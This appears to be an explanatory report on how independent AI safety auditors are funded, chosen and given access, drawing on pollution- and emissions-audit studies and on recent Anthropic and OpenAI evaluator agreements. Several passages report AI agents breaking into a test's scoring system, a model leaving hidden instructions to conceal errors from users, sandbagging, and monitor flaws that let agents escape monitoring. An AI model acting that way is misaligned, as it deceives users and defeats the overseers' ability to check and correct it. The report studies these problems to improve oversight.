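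An auditor who cares only about money will hide a serious fault if the expected profit from hiding it is greater than the expected loss from being caught. The expected profit is qV, where q is the increase in the auditor's chance of keeping the client and V is the profit from future work. The expected loss is dL, where d is the probability that someone discovers the omission and L is the resulting fines and lost business. With invented figures of q = 0.5, V = $3 million, d = 0.05 and L = $10 million, the expected profit is $1.5 million and the expected loss is $0.5 million, so this auditor would hide the fault.

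Most auditors care about more than money. But letting a company choose its auditor can make audits more lenient even if no auditor ever changes a report to please a client. Some auditors are stricter than others for honest reasons, and if companies tend to hire the lenient ones, the strict ones will slowly go out of business.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best test of this problem is a two-year experiment on factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

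Since 1996, Gujarat had required its dirtier plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Each audit team had to have four members with relevant degrees, could take on at most 15 plants a year, and needed a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report.

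Few people trusted the audit reports, and the regulator gave most of them only a cursory look. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but the measurements for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed four things for that half:

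1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. This covered the cost of the measurements and left a small profit.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not when or where they would happen.
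4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the ordinary system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution from plants in both groups.

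| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in audits compared with backchecks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

("Just under" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.)

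Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent were over it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent across all pollutants, though the surplus of readings just under the limit shows that some continued.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new one. Differences in honesty between auditors can't easily explain this. The result also counts against the more pessimistic theory that auditors who work closely with clients can't be impartial whatever their incentives.

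Some plants then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

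The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so average pollution could fall without many more plants obeying the law. These plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit. It did so in under 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than 50 percent over the limit.

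### Which change did the work

The researchers made all four changes at the same plants, so the experiment can't separate the effect of each one. Testing every combination would have left about 30 plants in each of 16 groups, too few to measure any effect well.

The formula shows why the parts of the scheme are hard to separate even in theory. Random assignment brings q close to zero, because a plant can't reward or punish an auditor it doesn't choose. Backchecks raise d. Better pay and the accuracy bonus raise L, because an auditor dropped from the scheme loses more. With the invented figures above, either raising d from 0.05 to 0.2 or setting q to zero would alone be enough to make honesty more profitable than dishonesty.

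But each change leaves a problem that another fixes. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of backchecks could make up the readings without visiting the plant, or accept a bribe. If auditors faced backchecks but plants still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. If auditors were assigned at random but paid less than the measurements cost, they would make up more readings.

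Two comparisons give some evidence about the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors who had recently been backchecked also became more accurate at ordinary plants, apparently because they realised that engineers might check those too. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could explain the results.

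Under pooled funding, a common fund pays auditors, and the audited company neither chooses nor directly pays its own. The Gujarat experiment supports pooled funding combined with random assignment, surprise checks and adequate pay, but provides little evidence about pooled funding alone. It also did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves and the plants paid nothing into it.

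The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. They roughly estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Even if those figures are some way off, better auditing seems well worth its cost.

### Emissions tests in New York

A study of New York garages suggests that a fixed fee isn't enough to keep an auditor honest if the customer can go elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car emissions tests at 11,423 private stations from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations couldn't charge more for a pass.

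Testing stations could still lose customers by failing their cars. Drivers whose car failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year. Most stations also sold repairs, and service and repairs on a single car could cost over $2,000 a year, far more than the test fee.

Each additional rival within 0.2 miles, roughly two city blocks, raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. About 7 percent of cars failed, so each additional rival led the station to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect is small, although the first rival to open nearby seems to have had about three times the average effect.

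The pattern fits cheating quite well, although nobody assigned rivals to stations at random, and busy areas might differ from quiet ones in other ways. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Almost all of the effect came from older cars, whose computers mechanics could more easily reset to hide a fault. New stations, which badly needed customers, responded to rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones.

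The state did try to catch cheating. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked the licences of 66 stations and suspended those of another 109. It made about one check for every 1,000 tests in the study, whereas Gujarat's engineers repeated one reading in five.

New York's stations already charged a fixed fee, so the Illinois ban on audit fees that depend on the result may not be enough while companies still choose their auditors. Bennett and colleagues' results also suggest that having many competing AI auditors could be worse than having a few, if the companies choose among them.

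An AI auditor has more reason to worry about its reputation than a garage that passes a smoky car, because it has a handful of famous clients and many expert readers. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation gives auditors a better reason to be accurate when there are few of them, and even in Gujarat they found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But they add that recent American history shows reputation isn't enough. For example, three agencies dominate the rating of American bonds, and companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid this way with one that investors pay. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

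### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first outside evaluator on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to let such evaluators in. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

Anthropic itself pays for Accenture's safety evaluation, but it said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It had proposed this in June in a policy document called the Advanced AI Framework, as The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes. Until such a fund exists, it plans to use different evaluators with different funding, reports Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each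 In Frontier AI Evaluation*. The arrangement would be more worrying if Anthropic saw nothing wrong with paying its own evaluator.

Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. That averages at least $200 million a year each, while Brundage and colleagues expected the deepest audits to cost several million dollars a year, so the money must be for much more than checking one company. The figure is also an expected investment, not a fee, so it doesn't show how much Accenture would lose if Anthropic ended the contract. But a firm that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a new line of work will want to keep its first customer.

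Accenture's other business with Anthropic is probably a greater concern than the fee. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group to persuade other companies to use Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on the model (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture also planned to give Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to tens of thousands of its developers, according to TechInformed. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that this makes Accenture the largest user of Claude Code.

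If Faculty's evaluators found that Claude sometimes deletes a client's files and hides it, publishing this would embarrass Anthropic and worry the clients to whom Accenture is recommending Claude. Accenture would therefore have a reason to hope for a good result even if Anthropic paid nothing for the evaluation. The New York garages had the same problem, because they made their money on repairs, not tests. American law restricts the other services that a financial auditor may sell to a company it audits.

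Accenture is a very large company with many other clients and a reputation to protect, so it could withstand a dispute with Anthropic better than a small specialist could. Its experience of how businesses use AI might also help it think of failures that a lab would miss. ITPro reports that the agreement isn't exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers. That would make it less dependent on Anthropic, but it would also be auditing Anthropic's competitors while selling Anthropic's product.

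If Accenture, which Anthropic pays, and METR, which it doesn't, separately examined the same safety claims, anyone could see whether the paid evaluator found fewer faults. One comparison would prove little because the two might differ in skill, but a consistent gap across several models would be stronger evidence that payment affects the findings.

### METR's money and its critics

METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic said in September that it was in talks for METR to take part in embedded evaluation using METR's own money. A company that pays METR nothing can't punish it by cutting its income, so V in the formula is roughly zero as far as fees are concerned.

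Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing money from companies and executives doesn't rule out money from people who have invested in those companies, or stop evaluators from having friends or former colleagues there. These ties could make METR gentler with Anthropic or harder on its rivals, but they aren't evidence that it has been either. In a field this small, most people who can do the work will know someone at a frontier developer, so METR could best answer its critics by publishing its donors' and evaluators' connections in detail.

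An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company for access. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR assessed, under an unpaid agreement, how far Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this itself. But it needs Anthropic to give it access again for future evaluations, and that access may be worth more to a research group than a fee.

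On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and the evaluator shouldn't accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

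Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business, assuming a joint sales group and tens of thousands of software users count as significant. METR appears to meet all of the conditions. But the conditions allow a company to choose its evaluator and pay it a flat fee, so a Gujarati auditor with one ordinary contract might have met them too. If the hope of being hired again counts as a reward, that auditor would fail, as would almost every evaluator that a company chooses and pays.

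### Four ways to pay

Who pays the auditor, who chooses it and who can dismiss it are separate questions, although people often treat them as one.

| Source of money | Who chooses the auditor | Who can end the work | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | The company | The company | The auditor wants next year's contract |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator and the company, by agreement | The company by withdrawing access, or donors by withdrawing money | Donors may have ties to AI companies, and may not give enough for every developer |
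| Pooled levy | The body that runs the fund | The same body | The companies may gain control of that body or refuse to pay |
| Government | An agency | The agency, or politicians who control its budget | Politicians may interfere or cut the money, and salaries may be too low |

A big advantage of a direct fee is that a company can start paying it immediately. The fee would do less harm if someone other than the company chose the auditor. A law could require each company to pay a standard fee to a firm that a public body picks at random. The company would still pay, but it would have little influence over the auditor. This would give most of the protection of a pool without the trouble of setting one up.

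Philanthropy has made evaluators like METR possible, but a company can still refuse to be evaluated. Donors also have other causes to fund, and it seems odd to ask charities to pay for inspecting some of the richest companies in the world.

A pooled levy would cost those companies very little. If a deep audit cost $5 million a year per developer, auditing five developers would cost $25 million a year. That would be 0.025 percent of their combined revenue if they earned $100 billion a year. Anthropic's planned investment of $200 million a year is eight times the cost of all five audits.

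Pooling developers' payments in a fund doesn't remove their influence unless the money is secure. Suppose each developer pays in proportion to its revenue, and the largest supplies 60 percent. If that company can leave whenever it likes, the fund's managers have almost as much reason to keep it happy as a private auditor would. Making payment compulsory or collecting it several years in advance would prevent this. The fund would also need a board that the companies don't control. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators in September but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. A single fund that picked every auditor would need particularly good rules for choosing its managers.

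Government funding solves the problem of companies that refuse to contribute. Taxpayers can't threaten to hire a different auditor, but the ministers who spend their money can. A government that wants its national AI company to win, or is one of the company's large customers, may not welcome a critical audit any more than the company does.

### An AI audit on the Gujarat plan

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a fund covers five frontier developers and has approved eight audit firms. It wants to know whether each company's safety testing team did what the company says it did.

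The fund first excludes any firm that has other business with a developer from the draw for that developer, then assigns auditors at random. In Gujarat the assignments were for each audit year, but an auditor needs months to learn how a frontier developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where getting to know a client is expensive, so the fund might choose three years. A company that feared a strict firm could try to disqualify it by offering it a consulting contract, so approved firms would have to turn down consulting work from any developer, including those they weren't currently auditing.

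Each auditor gets $5 million a year, whatever it finds. The fund sets the amount after estimating the staff and computing power the work requires, since auditors who can't afford to rerun a test will have to trust the company's reported results.

Suppose a company makes 40 factual claims about its tests, including that its testers gave the model 200 attempts at each biology task and that they tested the version customers now use. The auditor checks all 40 claims against the logs and repeats some of the tests. The company then has to keep its logs and a copy of the model for a second team, which rechecks eight randomly chosen claims without the auditor knowing which ones.

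If the auditor has approved one false claim, the second team has a 20 percent chance of checking it. With three false claims, the chance of checking at least one rises to about 50 percent (1 − 32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38), and with five, to 69 percent. These odds would worry an auditor who planned to approve a client's claims without checking them, but would be much less use against a single carefully chosen lie. The fund could improve the odds by always rechecking the few claims that matter most, along with a random selection of the rest.

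Suppose the logs show only 20 of the 200 attempts at each biology task. Under a direct contract, the auditor might accept the company's explanation that the other 180 were "informal", hoping to be rehired next year. Under this arrangement, the auditor has less reason to accept it, because the company can't end the assignment and someone else may soon check the same logs.

Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part of Gujarat's system to copy. If a $5 million fee varied with accuracy as pay did in Gujarat, the least accurate auditors would get about $3.9 million and the most accurate about $5.8 million. But with only five auditors, the ranking would depend a lot on luck. The fund should probably set a fixed standard instead, such as no serious error in the rechecked claims, and pay the bonus to every auditor who meets it.

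The fund should also limit the bonus to facts that two competent teams can settle. Gujarat's engineers measured the same pipes as the auditors with the same methods, so when their results differed, someone had usually made a mistake. Two teams can count the attempts in a log, but they may honestly disagree about whether 200 attempts were enough. If the fund paid auditors to agree with the second team on such judgments, they would learn to give the conventional answer, and an auditor who noticed a new danger might lose money for mentioning it.

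Rechecking the company's claims would also miss any danger the company never claimed to have tested for. The auditor would need time to look for missing tests, and the fund would have to judge that work by reading it, without a score.

Finally, somebody has to act on the reports. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off power or water to about one in ten plants, and the plants that cleaned up were the ones it was most likely to punish. An AI company that could ignore a bad audit would have little reason to give its testers more time, even if the auditor was honest.

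## Whether outside evaluators see enough to judge

An honest auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company shares too little information. Some outside evaluators can see only published documents, while others now work inside the company.

The AI Safety Index is an example of outsiders judging AI companies from published documents. Researchers at a nonprofit collect what each company has published and invite the company to fill in a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts then gives letter grades. The July 2025 edition covered seven companies and 33 indicators. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+.

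In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model before release. It said it reports their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". The survey also let companies answer that they had used outside testers but preferred not to name them.

From such answers, the panel can learn whether a company invites outsiders and how it describes their work, but not whether METR had enough time or which findings OpenAI thought irrelevant. A company that writes well about its tests could therefore get a better grade than one that tests well. The index is more useful for comparing what companies promise and seeing which ones won't answer.

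### Testing before release

Outsiders who test a model under contract see more. In its November 2025 statement, OpenAI says it gives testers, by default, a model that is ready, or meant to be ready, for the public. If the work requires it, they can also get early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), versions with fewer safeguards, some of the company's own test results, or the model's raw reasoning. The reasoning can reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly because it has recognised a test. Testers sometimes have little time to use this access. SecureBio, for example, had four days with Astra.

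OpenAI offers all its outside testers money or free use of its models, though some decline. The payment never depends on the results. But testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts.

OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts, which give it a lot of control over what testers can publish. Confidential information includes the contract's terms and anything a tester discovers by using an unreleased version of a model. If a tester finds that an early checkpoint helps with a dangerous chemical process, the tester needs OpenAI's written permission to publish the finding, even after OpenAI releases a later version. OpenAI might refuse because the details would help criminals, but the clause would also cover a finding that was only embarrassing. One excerpt lifts the restriction on most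 information after two years, when few people will still be using the model.

OpenAI has let testers publish several reports under this system, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1, but readers can't tell what the clause has kept secret.

Apollo's July 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which looked for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, illustrates another limit. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that the model posed a "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming" than the models it was compared with. This conclusion is careful, but it leaves open how risky the earlier models were.

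OpenAI has separately reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its training for future versions of itself to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Someone testing the finished model would have trouble discovering this, because the evidence is in the training records, which OpenAI doesn't list among the things it normally shares before a release.

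Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that a model capable of deception could behave well until a test is over if it knows it is being tested. Sometimes the model writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test, and testers can read this. If it doesn't, they have to examine the activity inside the model. They may also alter that activity, which researchers call steering, to make the model less aware of the test and see whether it behaves worse. Testers did this with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but nobody can do it through an ordinary connection to a model.

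### Six days at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in was closer to an accident investigation than a model test. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit carried it out. They started with two days at OpenAI and returned twice, for a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

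The three investigators couldn't read everything in that time. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. If the investigators had done nothing else for six eight-hour days, they would have had about seven seconds for each one. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these agents' work often missed key details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand.

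The inquiry added to OpenAI's own account. METR judged that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, more than to steal the answers. Locking away the answers therefore wouldn't have removed the main reason for the break-in, which matters to anyone designing the next test.

The inquiry was a narrow audit of OpenAI's testing, though, because OpenAI had limited it to the week that ended with the attack. METR refuses money from AI companies, which should have prevented OpenAI from influencing it through a fee. But the investigators could return only when OpenAI invited them.

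METR and Redwood Research also each sent one person to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they were escorted on site and worked on company devices that never left the premises. The two reviewers found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex programming agents get around security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions.

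Two outsiders found these flaws in three weeks, in a system that OpenAI's own staff had built. This is strong evidence that even brief access to code is worth having. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the fixes.

The public learned much less than OpenAI did. The company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions, so readers couldn't have known whether the worst findings were missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency next time.

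### The November agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI decides what each group gets based on the question that group is studying, so the terms vary a lot.

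METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and within those limits it chooses what to investigate. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a wider review of OpenAI's monitors, but not on what it will cover.

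Goodfire will analyse the insides of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but Goodfire will help build the models, which an auditor shouldn't do.

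Apollo's and Transluce's projects are more like audits.

| | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? |
| Length | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Team | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models, and checkpoints | A handful, with at least one that only OpenAI uses |
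| Records | Relevant code and training data, rewards, reasoning, monitoring flags | Selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
| Contact with staff | People OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others | Researchers OpenAI provides to explain the work |
| Limits on access | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on each request for more access |
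| Redaction | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Two reports | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |

Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing power and equipment. Transluce will publish what extra access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This disclosure may be the most valuable term in either agreement, because readers will learn of any request OpenAI turns down.

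The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. If Transluce studies such a model and finds that OpenAI's tests miss a serious danger, it can't tell the public. The Hugging Face break-in came from an internal test, so the rule could hide the kind of result people most want to know about. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above OpenAI's managers. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. The public will depend on its members to act on any findings Transluce can't publish.

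*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that a criminal could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company ran too few tests. OpenAI's protocols for the November agreements include disclosure periods, cooling-off periods and rules on declaring conflicts of interest.

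### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team planned 50 tests for subversion and dropped 20 to meet a deadline. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI attests that it is true, or if Apollo can confirm it from the test plan and logs it has access to. If OpenAI declines and Apollo can't find the records, Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to attest to a claim and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers might then learn that Apollo couldn't establish whether the tests were complete, but they probably wouldn't learn that an engineer had said they weren't.

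Some rule like this is reasonable, because employees repeat gossip and misremember numbers, and a formal statement from the company is better evidence than a remark over lunch. OpenAI would also find it hard to take back a fact it had attested to. But a request for an attestation could expose the source. If only three approved employees knew about the 20 missing tests, OpenAI could easily guess who had talked. After the dismissals in October, the engineer might decide not to mention the missing tests at all.

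### How close this comes to employee-like access

Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would have employee-like access, but Transluce says its own access "is not comparable" to that. None of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the groups seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. If someone who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance.

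Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, says that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He thinks Altman overpromised and that the company is quietly backing away. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already committed publicly, and he says nobody had a good answer.

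Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who works on AI policy, thinks the four projects are a reasonable first step but objects to the narrow scope of METR's work. The projects also include no check on whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says assessors are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, but Altman promised more than the accord calls for.

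"Employee-like" is a vague standard, since a large company doesn't show every employee everything. METR's October proposal for testing unreleased models gave a more useful definition, in which evaluators would ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have". An OpenAI employee studying whether the company's alignment tests were good enough could presumably message the people who wrote them and ask what they had left out. Transluce can do this only with the people OpenAI provides, so the agreements fall short even of METR's more modest standard. Still, the agreements let outsiders see training records that hardly anyone outside the company had seen a year earlier.

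In October, Anthropic gave METR more access, roughly as much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic describes embedded evaluators as people who can observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. METR is also investigating the incidents in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems.

METR's earlier review of Claude Opus 5.5 was much narrower, and METR said it hadn't assessed the model's alignment. The October agreement should let METR answer more questions, but a comparison with OpenAI will be more useful once evaluators at both companies have published their findings.

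### The security argument

Companies have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator's laptop may be easier to steal than a server in a data centre, and CNA reports that AI companies also worry about evaluators taking company secrets to rivals.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to replace this general worry with a list of particular risks. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, after three workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists. They identify seven risks:

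- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen or misused login details
- access that continues after the evaluator should have lost it

They also use three levels of access. At AL1, or black-box access, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, with only basic documentation. At AL2, or grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal workings, fine-tune it and read more about its training and safeguards. At AL3, or white-box access, they can see everything, including the weights, training data and the company's internal test findings. (These levels measure how much an evaluator can see. The AAL levels that Brundage and colleagues propose measure how confident an auditor can be.)

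The main tool is an "Access–Risk Matrix", which gives an indicative severity rating for each combination of access and risk. Hurel and colleagues then match the risks with technical, procedural or contractual precautions, starting from familiar security principles such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on time. They also say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should take each precaution.

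Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Questions and answers alone may not settle this, so the evaluator needs to read the model's internal activity and perhaps alter it. Read access makes theft a greater concern, and someone who can alter the activity might weaken a safeguard. The company could let the evaluator read the activity on site for four weeks, and alter it only in a separate copy that staff delete afterwards. The weights would then stay with the company, and the evaluator wouldn't touch the model that customers use.

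This is more helpful than arguing about whether evaluators should have "deep" access, because companies have less excuse for a blanket refusal and evaluators have to explain why they need something. The severity ratings are only expert judgements, though, and Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project. Hurel and colleagues also don't try to say how much access is enough. They point out that nobody has settled what "sufficient" means in the EU's Code of Practice, which requires companies to give outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources".

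### What evaluators could learn about budgets and workload

Hurel and colleagues list seven types of access, from questions and answers to computer hardware. None of them deals specifically with a testing team's staff, schedule or budget. That is understandable in a paper about the security of models, but these records would be among the safest to share because a thief couldn't use them to rebuild a model. Total computing power is more sensitive because competitors might learn about the next model from it, but a company could disclose what share of a testing team's computing request it granted without giving the total.

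OpenAI's agreements would reveal only some of this:

| Question about the testing team | Likely evidence | Could the first phase answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| How many attempts did each alignment test get? | Test results and transcripts | Probably, for the tests Transluce can see |
| What did the tests and monitors miss during training? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Partly, for the one run METR will study |
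| How many people ran the tests, and for how long? | Interviews and staff records | Only if OpenAI provides the records or attests to what staff say |
| How many days did the testers ask for and get? | Launch plans and internal messages | Probably not |
| How much computing power did managers refuse them? | Budget requests | Probably not |

Evaluators are therefore more likely to discover that a test was weak than to find out why. Transluce might see that a test for deception had only 30 attempts, but not whether the testers ran out of time or thought 30 was enough. The first explanation calls for a later launch date, and the second for better testers or a better test. Transluce's follow-on project in 2027, which should last about eight weeks, might help because it is meant to cover release decisions.

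METR has a better chance of answering these questions at Anthropic. If the risk assessment teams can see how many days the testers got before a release, METR probably can too. Its employees can also ask the testers directly, since Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR.

Transluce could start at OpenAI without a new agreement. It could choose one recent release and ask how many people, days and computing hours the testers requested, and how many they received. If OpenAI refused to answer, Transluce could say so in its report.

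## Whether there are enough competent auditors, and who checks them

Someone would have to ask every frontier developer questions like these, and few organisations can. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The best known already split limited resources between developers. METR has people inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, and SecureBio works with both companies.

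Evaluators' funding is growing quickly. In August 2026 METR announced that it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC's October report on evaluators, which Formosa Deportiva republished. CNBC took the 2024 figure from METR's tax filing. The comparison probably exaggerates the growth, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. If they paid the $71 million over three years, METR would get about $24 million a year, less than twice what it received in 2024. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) had already announced commitments of about $17 million from a group of donors.

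Investors are also putting money into for-profit evaluators. Vals AI, which tests how well models do the work of particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year. Irregular, which gives models hacking tasks in closed environments, has about 45, according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*

| Organisation | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| METR, nonprofit | Fewer than 50 full-time | About $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 |
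| Irregular, for-profit | About 45 | About $80 million from investors |
| Vals AI, for-profit | About 30 | $40 million funding round in August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, government | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About £66 million a year |

METR, Irregular and Vals AI together have at most about 125 people, or one for about every 90 at the four developers in Olson's March headcount. Not all of them look for catastrophic dangers. Some test how well a model does legal or financial work, and those tests are mainly useful to the model's customers.

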